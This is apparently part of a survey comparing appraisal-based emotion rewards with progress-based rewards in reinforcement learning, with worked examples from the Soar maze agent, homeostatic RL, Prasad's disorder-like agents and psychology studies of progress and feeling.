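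Mood softens this effect. In the model, the emotion is the current set of appraisals, and the mood is a running average of past emotions. In each cycle, the mood moves 10% of the way toward the emotion on every dimension and decays by 1%. If the emotion's conduciveness stays at 0.8 for ten cycles, the mood's conduciveness rises from 0 to about 0.5.

The agent's feeling combines the emotion and the mood, one dimension at a time. For values v₁ and v₂, the function first adds up

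S = ±(b^(10|v₁|) − 1) ± (b^(10|v₂|) − 1)

where each term takes the sign of its v. The result is 0.1 × log_b(|S| + 1), with the sign of S and a limit of 1 in either direction. The base b is e (about 2.72) if the two values have the same sign and 1.1 if they have opposite signs.

| Mood | Emotion | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

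Two small values combine to nearly their sum, the larger of two big values dominates, and opposite values cancel. The intensity formula then applies to the feeling. In the earlier example, the agent was certain and right, so its emotion had a surprise factor of 0. If recent surprises have left the mood with a discrepancy of 0.3, the feeling also has a discrepancy of 0.3 and a surprise factor of 0.3, so the agent still has a feeling on an uneventful step.

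### Giving up, and learning

In the 2009 model, feelings directly influence behaviour only by making the agent more likely to give up. During a subtask, the agent can abandon its goal if the feeling's conduciveness is negative, and the chance rises steeply with the feeling's intensity. Marinier and colleagues tested the model in five mazes, with 1,000 trials in each. The goal was 44 moves away in four mazes and unreachable in the fifth. The first two mazes required no subtasks, so the agent couldn't give up. In the others it sometimes did, and negative feelings outnumbered positive ones only in the impossible maze. The agent gave up slightly sooner there than in its failed trials in the hardest solvable maze, because it detected that its subtasks weren't bringing it closer to the goal.

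Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do this without emotions. A rule such as "stop after a certain number of subtasks without a new best" might do as well. They had no human data or comparable system to test the model against, so the results mainly show that it behaves coherently.

In 2008, Marinier and Laird used the intensity of the agent's feeling, positive or negative, as its reward. *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (2016) describes appraisal as the source of this intensity in such schemes.

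Marinier and Laird's agent had to find its way through a maze while sensing only the adjacent cells and its Manhattan distance to the goal, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps ignoring walls. In 50 trials of 15 episodes, they compared a standard reinforcement learner with agents whose feelings were based on emotion alone and agents whose feelings also included mood. The agents with feelings learned faster than the standard learner.

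This comparison can't show that emotion improved learning beyond what a reward for progress alone would have achieved. Goal relevance and conduciveness both depend on whether a direction leads toward the goal, so the agents with feelings received information about distance through their reward. A better control would have been an agent rewarded only for the change in its distance to the goal. If that agent had learned just as quickly, suddenness, power and mood would have been unnecessary for learning this maze.

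Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, presents intrinsic motivation as a possible practical benefit of emotions. It also extends the model so that the agent automatically sets its learning rate and how much it explores.

### Letting a search choose the weights

Marinier and colleagues chose their intensity formula by hand, and they write that there was little theory or evidence to guide them. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, left more of the choice to a search. They gave their agents four reward features based on common appraisal dimensions: novelty, motivation (how much a situation bears on the agent's goals), valence and control. The reward is a weighted sum:

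r = θ₁ × novelty + θ₂ × motivation + θ₃ × valence + θ₄ × control

The weights θ stay fixed while an agent learns. To choose them, the designers let an agent learn with each of several sets of weights and measure its fitness, meaning how well it does at what they care about, such as finding food. They keep the weights that produce the fittest agent. Evolution may have shaped emotions in a similar way, since animals act on their feelings but are selected for surviving and reproducing.

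In several foraging scenarios, agents with optimized weights did better than agents rewarded only for the goal, particularly where they could perceive little of their surroundings. One likely reason is that the features depend on the history of the agent's interactions with its environment. Suppose a forager senses only its own cell and stands at an empty berry bush. The bush looks the same whether the forager stripped it a minute ago or has never been there. A novelty feature that counts visits differs between the two cases, so a reward that includes it can partly substitute for memory by encouraging the forager to look elsewhere.

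These results support tuned combinations of features more than they support appraisal theory, because four other informative features might have worked just as well after the same search. The search also takes a lot of computation, since measuring the fitness of each set of weights means training an agent with it. Weights that suit one scenario may not suit another.

### Penalizing a sense of control

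The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers frequently use emotional and cognitive variables as rewards. Another survey, *Artificial Emotion* (2025), calls defining such rewards a central challenge.

The most thorough recent experiments use appraisals to deliberately produce behaviour resembling psychological disorders. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained PPO agents in small grid worlds, where a program computes six appraisals at each step. Two of them, motivational relevance and goal congruence, measure how close the agent is to the goal. Coping potential is the share of threats that the agent can't currently see. Anticipation is high when a small network has predicted the latest reward correctly.

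The other two appraisals, certainty and novelty, come from the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions. Certainty is high when the agent strongly prefers one action. Novelty measures how far the probabilities are from equal, so it is high in the same situation. An agent walking a familiar route would therefore score high on novelty, which shows that a formula may not measure the appraisal it is named after.

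All six appraisals go to the part of the agent that estimates values, but only coping potential changes the reward. Prasad imitates anxiety by subtracting a weight times (1 − coping potential) from the reward at every step, which penalizes the agent for each threat in view. To imitate mania, Prasad subtracts a weight times coping potential, so the agent is penalized for being safe.

In the anxiety test, a valuable goal lies at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lies the same distance away along an open route. The table gives the results for both penalties, with 30 training runs per weight for anxiety and ten for mania:

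| Penalty weight | None | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety: share choosing the valuable goal | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mania: death rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The anxious choice can be predicted with simple arithmetic. Suppose the corridor takes ten steps, half of the threats are in view throughout, and the agent doesn't discount. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalties in the corridor add up to 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. That leaves 0.5 of a reward of 1, which is still more than the 0.15 at the other goal. With a weight of 0.2, the penalties cancel the whole reward and the agent takes the open route. Prasad acknowledges that penalizing threats will naturally make an agent avoid them, and treats these results as a check that the penalty works.

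Prasad also tested whether any penalty of the same size would work. Some runs shuffled the appraisals among time steps, others replaced them with random numbers, and others used a different appraisal for the penalty. With these changes, the agents avoided the lava corridor at most 20% of the time, compared with 100% for the original penalty. This makes sense because both goals are equally far away, so a penalty unrelated to the threats adds up to about the same on either route and gives the agent no reason to prefer the open one.

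Dying ends the episode and stops the penalties, which may explain the mania result more simply than a preference for danger. Suppose each step has a penalty of 0.1, the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 15 steps away, and the lava is three steps away. Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a total of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while dying in the lava gives −0.3. The same incentive sent an agent in the corridor into the pit when every step had a negative reward.

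Two of Prasad's other findings fit this explanation. The shuffling test had a weaker effect on mania than on anxiety, as expected if part of the incentive came from a penalty the agent received at every step, whatever it could see. When Prasad lowered the manic agents' discount factor, their death rate fell to zero. Prasad argues that a short-sighted agent won't commit to a dangerous approach that takes several steps. But a lower discount factor also makes future penalties matter less, so the agent has less to gain from dying. An experiment in which episodes continued after contact with lava could distinguish between these two explanations.

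The most informative experiment removed the penalties. Manic agents stopped dying once Prasad trained them further without the penalty. Anxious agents mostly stayed anxious, choosing the valuable goal only 20% of the time. They never entered the corridor, so they never learned that the penalty there was gone. Prasad then penalized the safe route and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. Afterwards, the agents chose the valuable goal 93% of the time. A temporary reward can therefore have lasting effects if it keeps an agent from the experience that would correct its estimates.

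Prasad describes the disorders as computational analogies, and nobody has checked the labels against data from people or animals.

### Other people's feelings

Language models trained on emotions are usually trained on someone else's emotions, such as a user's. In *RLVER* (2025), a model talks with a simulated user whose emotion score changes after each reply, and the reward is the score at the end of the conversation. *EmoLLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model reasons from the facts of a situation to the user's state and emotion, and then to a strategy for replying. The appraisals in this reasoning are the model's estimates of how the user sees the situation. Neither method rewards the model for how a situation affects the model's own goals.

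### Changing priorities instead of rewards

An emotion could also change which of an agent's goals comes first. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, contrast this with adding emotion to the reward. They first train an agent to pursue several objectives, such as energy, achievement and safety, under any set of weights. They then freeze this agent and train a second network to choose the weights in each state, rewarding that network only for a higher-level goal such as long-term survival.

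A simplified example with two objectives shows how the weights work. Recharging has a value of 0.9 for energy and 0.1 for achievement, and exploring has 0.2 and 0.8:

| Weights (energy, achievement) | Recharge | Explore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

In Liu and colleagues' grid worlds, the second network learned to favour energy early and could switch to achievement once no energy was left to collect. Agents using it survived better than agents using the fixed weights or handwritten rules that the team tried. Sequeira's agents also had weights that a search had optimized for an outside goal, but those weights were the same in every state.

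This design limits both the effect of a bad emotion and how good the behaviour can be, because the second network can only choose among behaviours that the frozen agent already has. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible policy depends on how closely the available behaviours can match that policy.

They call the learned weights "emotional preferences" but define them only as state-dependent priorities. They don't claim to have modelled human emotion, and their experiments don't depend on the word "emotional".

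### Reading appraisals off the learning process

In the models described so far, appraisals influence what the agent does. In *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) instead train an agent on an ordinary task with an ordinary reward, then compute appraisals from its learning signals to predict what a person in the same situation would feel. Liu and colleagues point out that the predicted emotion does not influence the agent's choices or learning.

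The central quantity, Δ, is the correction that Q-learning makes to its estimate after each step, including the learning rate α. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent's estimates implied and negative when they turn out worse. The model uses four appraisals:

| Appraisal | Calculated from |
|---|---|
| Suddenness | How rarely this action has led from s to s′ |
| Goal relevance | The size of Δ, ignoring its sign |
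| Conduciveness | 0.5 + 0.5Δ, with Δ limited to between −1 and 1 |
| Power | The average action value in the new state minus the lowest one |

An agent in the corridor has only the task reward, initial estimates of zero and an α of 0.5. The first time it steps from cell 3 into the goal, Δ is 0.5 and conduciveness is 0.75. The second time, Δ is 0.25 and conduciveness is 0.63. After many visits, the agent's estimates already include the goal's value, which hasn't changed, so Δ is close to 0 and conduciveness is close to 0.5, which is neutral.

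Power, by contrast, doesn't fade with learning. In cell 3, a fully trained agent's three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so its power is about 0.09. In cell 0 its power is only about 0.02, because the choice of move matters less there. If every action had the same value, power would be zero.

Power lets the model predict different emotions for the same setback. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen describe a trainee and an expert who run into the same computer error during important work. The error is bad for both, so conduciveness is low. The trainee can't fix it and feels desperate, while the expert feels angry because fixing it will take time. A classifier uses Scherer's published patterns to convert each pattern of appraisals into intensities for named emotions. The researchers then compared these predictions with people's answers about short written scenarios.

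Earlier models made a similar link with fewer appraisals. Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker derived joy and distress from the learning update, and hope and fear from the value of the current state. In their simulations, joy faded with repetition, and joy and distress appeared before hope and fear. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) also models joy and distress as the error in the agent's value estimates, and argues that this explains why strong feelings, good or bad, tend to come with high arousal.

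An appraisal designed to predict feelings can be a poor reward. Suppose a designer added this conduciveness score to the task reward in the corridor. Once the agent's original estimates were accurate, every step would have a neutral score of 0.5. Entering the goal from cell 3 would earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and waiting in cell 3 forever would earn 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent would stop one cell short of the goal, as it did under the level reward. Moving the neutral point to zero would remove that incentive without changing the emotions the model predicts.

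## Cognitive models in which progress is the signal

Some psychological models derive feeling or reward from progress alone, without a long list of appraisals. In 1990, Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that people feel good when they approach a goal faster than they expected and bad when they approach it more slowly.

### Progress compared with an expected rate

*Velocity Feedback* (Mak, 2014) describes the theory as two feedback loops. The first works like a thermostat, comparing the person's present state with the goal and prompting action as long as there is a gap. The second compares how quickly the gap is closing with an acceptable rate. When progress is slower than that rate, the person feels bad and doubts that they will succeed, and when it is faster, they feel good and confident. The strength of the feeling is proportional to the difference between the two rates, so progress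 at the acceptable rate feels neutral.

With Φ as the progress measure, the feeling over one step is

feeling = k[Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − v*]

where v* is the progress the person expects per step and k is a positive constant.

Suppose two students each write a 60-page thesis at a steady two pages a day and finish on day 30. One expected to write three pages a day and the other expected one. With k = 1 and progress counted in pages, the first student's feeling is −1 every day, even on the last, and the second's is +1. A student who expected two pages a day would feel neutral throughout, even with one page to go, because the formula doesn't include the remaining distance.

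In the theory, a bad feeling makes people try harder and a good one lets them ease off, so the second loop brings the rate of progress back to the expected rate. A reinforcement learner that received this feeling as its reward would instead try to make it as good as possible.

If a designer used the feeling as a reward anyway, it would be a difference reward with v* subtracted at every step. In the corridor, with v* = 0.1, an agent in cell 2 earns 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.29, by walking to the goal, and −0.75 by moving to cell 3 and waiting there forever. The agent therefore hurries to the goal. But if the expected progress v* is 0.5, twice what the agent can make in a step, every step has a negative reward, and the agent may do better by ending the episode early. With a pit beside cell 0, for example, an agent in that cell loses about 0.86 by walking to the goal and only 0.5 by jumping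 in.

### Does slow progress feel bad?

Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, tested whether satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing as well as on its level. According to Mak, they asked people which of two imaginary salaries or class rankings would satisfy them more. People preferred an outcome that had risen to a certain level over one that had stayed there, and preferred either to one that had fallen there. They also preferred a faster improvement that ended at a lower level to a slower one that ended higher.

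In a questionnaire study from the same year, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, Hsee, Abelson and Salovey found that the rate of change mattered more to satisfaction when they described an outcome in terms of change. It also mattered more for things people do for enjoyment than for means to an end, and more for outcomes people could control.

Three years later, the same researchers showed people two curves that unfolded side by side. People were more satisfied with the curve whose rate of change improved more, even when both ended at the same height. Carver and Scheier's formula predicts this if people expect the rate they have just experienced, because then only speeding up feels good.

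All of these were judgments about outcomes that didn't affect the participants. Mak describes two later experiments with tasks that people actually performed, although the feedback was fake in both:

- **Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002):** Participants guessed which foreign words matched an English word. Their moods improved if their reported scores rose from round to round and worsened if the scores fell.
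- **Chang, Johnson and Lord (2010):** Participants had six rounds to reach a score of nine out of ten on a test of made-up grammar rules. The experimenters varied the reported distance from the goal and the reported speed separately. Faster progress made people more satisfied and more hopeful, and it partly made up for a large remaining distance.

These experiments support a link between speed and feeling, but they don't establish that comparison with an expected speed causes it. Slow progress also makes failure more likely, which is unpleasant in itself. *Reconsidering the Trade-off between Speed and Accuracy*, by Beck, Scholer and colleagues, describes two experiments from 2017 that addressed this problem. Halfway through a task, some participants began to progress more slowly, while others lost some of the progress they had made. Both groups were equally likely to finish on time. Frustration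 faded in those who had lost progress but persisted in those who had slowed down.

The two groups still worked at different speeds, so Beck and colleagues ran another experiment in which only the expected speed differed. They paid 92 students five cents for each correct calculation of a fictional truck driver's pay. The students had no deadline and could stop whenever they liked. Each piece of information took two seconds to appear. One group had practised with this delay, while the other had practised without it and then read that a problem with the program would slow them down.

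The groups worked equally fast, but the students who had practised without the delay were more frustrated. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the task 3.7 for frustration, compared with 2.8 for the others. More frustrated students also made more mistakes. Whether they put in less effort depended on the measure of frustration.

This is the most direct support for Carver and Scheier's comparison, but it is fragile. The main differences in frustration were barely significant (p = 0.038 to 0.042), and the researchers didn't preregister the study. Only one group read that the program had a fault, and that news could have annoyed them regardless of how the fault affected their speed. A third group that read about a harmless fault and then worked at the speed they had practised would have helped to separate these effects.

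Progress also affects whether people keep a goal. Mak describes a study by Donovan and Williams (2003) that followed athletes over an eight-week season. At the same distance from their goals, athletes were more likely to lower them in the second half of the season, when less time remained to catch up. In an investment exercise by Kolz (1994), people who had experienced faster progress kept putting money into a failing project, so a high rate of progress can keep people committed to a goal they should drop.

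### A robot that monitors its own improvement

In *Tracking Emotions* (Schillaci, Ciria and Lara, 2020), the rate of progress controls how a simulated robot explores. The robot learns to move a camera so that it sees a chosen image. For each goal image, it records the distance between that image and the one it predicts its movement will produce. It favours goals for which this error is falling steeply.

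The robot also regularly tests its predictions on a fixed set of examples and fits a straight line to its recent errors. The slope determines how much random noise the robot adds to its movements and how many past errors it keeps for each goal. Schillaci and colleagues report that this system did better than versions with fixed goals and fixed noise.

The paper cites Carver and Scheier's theory as an inspiration, but the robot's signal is closer to learning progress than to goal progress. The error for a goal falls from one attempt to the next as the robot gets better at reaching that goal, whereas Φ rises within a single attempt.

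### Reward as the reduction of a need

The natural measure of progress in relieving hunger or cold is how far the body is from the state it needs to be in. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of motivation on the reduction of such needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a reinforcement learning model.

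The animal's internal state H is a list of quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal value. The drive D measures the distance from the set points, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H′)

The exponents n and m determine how the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. If we define Φ as −D, the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a plain difference reward.

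Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when γ is below 1, a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards also minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. They compare paths that end at the set point. If the drive starts at D₀ and is D₁, D₂ and so on after each step, adding up the rewards gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can earn more only by keeping the later drives low. The second term is the level reward that appears in any difference reward when it is discounted. Such a term could trap an agent in a dead end, but here it rewards the animal for staying healthy.

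Suppose an animal's temperature is 4 degrees too low and the drive equals the number of degrees from the set point:

| Path | Drive after each step | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm up at once | 2, 0, 0 | 3.80 | 4 |
| Wait, then warm up | 4, 2, 0 | 3.42 | 4 |
| Get colder, then warm up | 6, 2, 0 | 3.22 | 4 |

Without discounting, the second term is zero and all three paths earn the same. A path through a nearly fatal temperature would also earn 4, because the reward for warming up again would cancel the whole loss. The incentive is already weak when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the best path in the table earns only 0.06 more than the worst.

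Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive at any discount factor. The reward would be D(H) − γD(H′), and every path in the table would earn exactly 4.

Keramati and Gutkin think their result explains why animals discount the future, but that conclusion depends on their choice of reward. An animal that received −D at every moment would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting. However, it could also escape the penalties of a long famine by dying, like the agent that jumps into the pit. A difference reward doesn't create that incentive, because staying equally hungry and dying at that level of hunger both earn 0.

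### What the model explains about animals

When n > m > 1, the model reproduces several familiar facts about motivation. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal whose only need is food is the square of its food deficit.

| Animal's state | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|
| Lacks 5 units of food | 25 − 16 = 9 |
| Lacks 2 units of food | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Lacks 2 units of food and 5 of water | √641 − √626 ≈ 0.3 |

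In Keramati and Gutkin's model, food is worth more to an animal when it is hungrier and less when it is thirsty. They cite experiments in which rats worked harder for food after going without it, and others in which one need suppressed efforts to satisfy another. The model also produces risk aversion. For an animal that lacks two units, one certain unit is worth 3, while an even chance of two units or none is worth 2 on average.

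The model predicts that a large enough meal produces a negative reward. If the same animal ate 5 units, it would overshoot its set point by 3 and receive a reward of 4 − 9 = −5. Earlier models multiplied the size of the meal by the animal's hunger, so they predict that a larger meal is always more rewarding.

One objection to Hull's theory was that animals often act before they have any need, and may even create one. In an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham (1980), rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

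Warming up early moves the body away from its set point, so the first reward is negative. But the warming prevents a larger drop in temperature later, and the return includes both effects. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. An animal needs to learn values as well as receive rewards for progress, because if it counted only the immediate reward, it would never warm up early.

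### Taste as an estimate of progress

An experiment by McFarland (1969) raises an objection that is harder to answer. He gave thirsty animals a key to peck that delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach, and only the animals that received water by mouth learned to use the key. If reducing a need is rewarding, water should be rewarding however it reaches the body.

Keramati and Gutkin therefore base the reward on an estimate of how much the food or water will reduce the drive. The estimate comes from taste and other sensations in the mouth, so the animal receives the reward at once, before digestion. The internal state changes only with what the body absorbs. This fits another of McFarland's findings, that the animals needed the same amount of water to be satisfied whichever way it entered the body.

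The revision preserves the theory by using a progress measure that can be wrong, as a robot's progress model can. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so an animal that relies on taste overestimates how much saccharin reduces its hunger. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable no longer holds if such estimates are biased.

Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. With the squared drive and T = 2, an animal at its set point earns 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 for eating one more unit of food, so it eats. A second unit would earn it 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so it stops one unit above its set point.

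The evidence for the model consists mostly of simulations that reproduce the general pattern of earlier results, and some of its predictions still need to be tested experimentally. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses the model to explain how brain responses to salt vary with need and taste, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends it to eating over longer periods. The model doesn't cover rewards without a bodily set point, such as companionship or novelty.

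### Reaching an arbitrary goal

People also care about goals that meet no bodily need, such as picking the better of two symbols on a screen. Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* that reaching such a goal is itself rewarding.

They reanalysed an experiment by Bavard and colleagues in which 800 people learned about pairs of symbols by trial and error. In each pair, one symbol gave a prize 75% of the time and the other gave the same prize 25% of the time. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. People then chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time.

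Molinaro and Collins explain this with a reward that has two parts:

reward = ω × (goal reached) + (1 − ω) × (points)

The first part is 1 if the person got the best result available in that pair and 0 otherwise. The weight ω varies from person to person. The formula produces the mistake if, for example, 10 points count as 1, 1 point counts as 0.1, and ω is 0.5. The symbol worth 2.5 points then has an average reward of 0.25. The symbol worth 0.75 points has a higher average, 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.41, because it reached the goal more often.

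A rival explanation is that people rescale each result relative to the worst and best results in its set. Both models predict the mistake, but the goal model best described about 34% of participants and the rescaling model about 19%. Three other models best described the rest.

The two explanations differ more clearly when there are three options. If these are worth about 14, 50 and 86 points, rescaling gives the middle one a value of 0.5, halfway between the others. The goal signal is 0 for the middle option, the same as for the worst. Molinaro and Collins tested people on sets like this in a preregistered experiment, and the goal model again described their choices better. A second group of participants gave the same result.

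These participants also earned points, so the goal was never entirely separate from an outside reward. Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment by McDougle and colleagues (2022) in which even abstract goals that people had encoded only once took on value and contributed to the brain signals involved in learning values.

Together, these studies provide good evidence that people can find it rewarding to reach a goal that someone has just given them. They provide much less evidence about progress. Molinaro and Collins's signal is all or nothing, like a task reward, and each choice took only one step, so there was no partial progress to reward.

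### Dopamine on the way to a goal

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that progress itself releases dopamine, a brain chemical important for learning from rewards. The paper distinguishes two mental states. While choosing a goal, people weigh its costs and benefits carefully. Once they have committed to it, they mainly value progress toward it, and the dopamine released by each bit of progress reinforces the actions that produced that progress.

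This theory adds the switch between the two states, which could explain why a person hesitates over which important task to start but then plays solitaire for hours. The game provides small, steady steps forward, and the player has stopped asking whether finishing it is worthwhile. A long period without progress eventually leads the person to reconsider. O'Reilly and colleagues built a computational model to show that the parts can work together, but their argument for dopamine release at each step begins with everyday observations like these.

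Recordings from animals are more direct. In 2013, Howe and colleagues reported that dopamine in rats' brains rose gradually as the rats ran through a maze toward a reward. Researchers disagree about what such a ramp represents. It could signal value, which rises as the reward gets closer. It could also signal a reward prediction error, the correction that drives value learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

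In the corridor, an agent that walks from cell 0 to cell 3 passes through values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so a value signal would ramp up. If those estimates are accurate, the prediction error is 0 at every step. The prediction error can therefore ramp up only if the animal's estimates stay somewhat inaccurate, perhaps because the animal is unsure of its exact location.

Moving the animal suddenly toward the goal can distinguish the two explanations. If the agent jumps from cell 1 to cell 3, its value rises from 0.81 to 1 and stays high, while its prediction error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = 0.09 for one step and then returns to 0. Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with mice in a virtual corridor and recorded brief bursts of dopamine at the jumps, which favours the prediction-error explanation.

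If that interpretation is right, the ramps are poor evidence that the brain rewards progress. The prediction error has the form of a potential-based shaping reward with V as the potential, but in this theory it corrects the animal's forecasts of reward and isn't a reward itself. The error also depends on expectations, as feeling does in Carver and Scheier's theory.

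## How progress rewards and appraisal rewards differ

Progress rewards and appraisal rewards both give an agent feedback before it reaches its goal, and the same learning algorithm can use either. They differ on five points:

| | Progress reward | Appraisal reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it evaluates | How far along the agent is toward a goal | Several aspects of a situation, such as novelty, control and conduciveness |
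| Expectations and history | Usually ignores both | Usually depends on both |
| Once the agent has learned the task | Stays the same | Often fades, if the agent's predictions have improved |
| The best policy | Unchanged in potential-based form | No general guarantee |
| Purpose | Efficient learning of a task that someone has chosen | An account of where a mind's rewards come from, and sometimes also efficient learning |

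Progress rewards and appraisal rewards overlap in conduciveness. The Soar agent of Marinier and colleagues rates a direction as conducive if it is open and leads toward the current goal, and as unconducive if it is blocked or leads away. For an open direction, conduciveness therefore usually has the same sign as a reward for reducing the distance to the goal. But the agent appraises whatever it attends to, so it can appraise a wall negatively just by noticing it, whereas the distance reward is zero until the agent moves.

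Marinier and colleagues say their agent's way of describing its surroundings would suit any task in which obstacles can block the path and the agent can estimate its distance to the goal. The appraisal formula can stay the same across tasks, but in this model it still needs a measure of progress as an input.

The overlap is smaller in Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen's model, where a step toward the goal along a familiar route is neutral.

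### One step around a wall

In the maze example from the Soar model, the goal is four cells east of the agent and a wall fills the next cell. The agent has to step north, which puts it five moves from the goal if one ignores walls. With Φ equal to minus this distance, the difference reward is

−5 − (−4) = −1

When the Soar agent's subtask is to reach the next column, a move north is sideways. The agent's first subtask counts as good by default, which raises conduciveness.

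Marinier and colleagues describe most of these appraisals only as high or low, so the numbers below are illustrative. The formula halves the last four numbers before averaging.

| Appraisal of north | Value | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unpredictability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Goal relevance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 0 |
| Conduciveness | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Control | +0.8 | 0.4 |
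| Power | +0.8 | 0.4 |

The total is 2.1, and dividing by seven gives 0.3. Suppose the agent predicted an open path toward the goal with an outcome probability of 0.8, and north differs from that prediction by 0.3. The surprise factor is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. With a neutral mood, the intensity is 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.11. Conduciveness is positive, so the reward is +0.11.

Conduciveness makes up less than a tenth of the total but determines its sign. If it were −0.4, as it might be before the agent sets the subtask, the reward would be −0.11. Values of +0.1 and −0.1 would also give about +0.11 and −0.11, so a tiny change in conduciveness near zero can reverse the whole reward, whereas a difference reward has no such jump.

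The agent's past can also reverse the reward's sign. After about ten cycles of attending to obstacles with a conduciveness of −0.8, the agent's mood has a conduciveness of about −0.5. Combined with the +0.4 for north, this gives a feeling of about −0.14, so the same step from the same cell now earns a negative reward. A detour that begins farther from the goal than an earlier one also counts as a bad subtask, which lowers conduciveness.

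### The information behind the difference

Other distance rewards also stop penalizing the step north if they use more information than the distance itself, and they don't require the agent to have emotions. In this comparison, the wall fills only one cell, so the shortest path around it takes six moves from the starting cell and five from the cell to the north. The rewards are on different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

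| Reward | Information beyond the distance | Reward for moving north |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance, ignoring walls | None | −1 |
| New best distance only | Shortest distance so far | 0 |
| Change in distance to the next column | The subtask | 0 |
| Change in the length of the shortest path | A map | +1 |
| Soar feeling | The subtask, the record of earlier subtasks and the other appraisals | +0.11 |

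The positive feeling is also less informative than the +1 from the map. The Soar agent can't tell which way round the wall is shorter, and it appraises north and south alike. If north led to a dead end, the feeling would still be +0.11, while the shortest-path reward would be negative. The appraisal makes a detour acceptable, but the agent has to find the right one by trial and error.

### The missing control

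Marinier and Laird's 2008 maze experiment lacked a fair control, which would have been an agent with the same senses and learning algorithm but rewarded only for the change in its distance to the goal. No one appears to have published a test against such an agent.

If the agent with appraisal rewards won such a test, that alone wouldn't show that the appraisals were responsible. An agent rewarded only for getting closer can get stuck at the wall, and it might lose because it lacks a subtask. A further control should therefore be rewarded using only the subtask and the record of the shortest distance. The experimenter could also keep the full formula but shuffle the values of suddenness, control and power among time steps, much as Prasad did in the anxiety experiment. If the agent learned just as quickly with shuffled values, those appraisals would have contributed nothing specific to the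 maze.

In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens describes wider problems that make claims about appraisals hard to test. Researchers had no shared benchmarks and reinvented similar tasks under new names without first replicating each other's results. Small differences between tasks could greatly affect the results.

They also disagreed about what to calculate. Broekens gives two equally plausible definitions of control. One compares the value of the current situation with the value of the next, and the other is the gap between the highest and lowest values available in the next situation.

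In the corridor, the choice of definition could decide whether a test of "rewarding control" succeeds or fails. For a trained agent that waits in cell 3, comparing successive situations gives 0 because nothing changes, while the gap between the best and worst actions there is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the agent waited forever and received this gap as a bonus at every step, the bonuses would add up to 1.9, which is more than the task reward of 1 for entering the goal.

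### Expectations and fading

An ordinary progress reward pays the same amount for a step however often the agent has taken it. In the corridor, a step toward the goal earns 0.25 on the first walk and on the thousandth. (Carver and Scheier's feeling, which compares progress with an expected rate, is an exception.)

Appraisal rewards usually treat expected success differently than progress rewards do. In a simpler task from Marinier and colleagues, a light comes on and the agent presses a button to turn it off, certain that this will work. When the light goes off, the agent's feeling is positive with an intensity of 1, which drops to 0 as soon as the agent confirms its prediction. If the light stays on, the feeling is negative and stays at full intensity. A progress reward would reward the agent every time it turned the light off.

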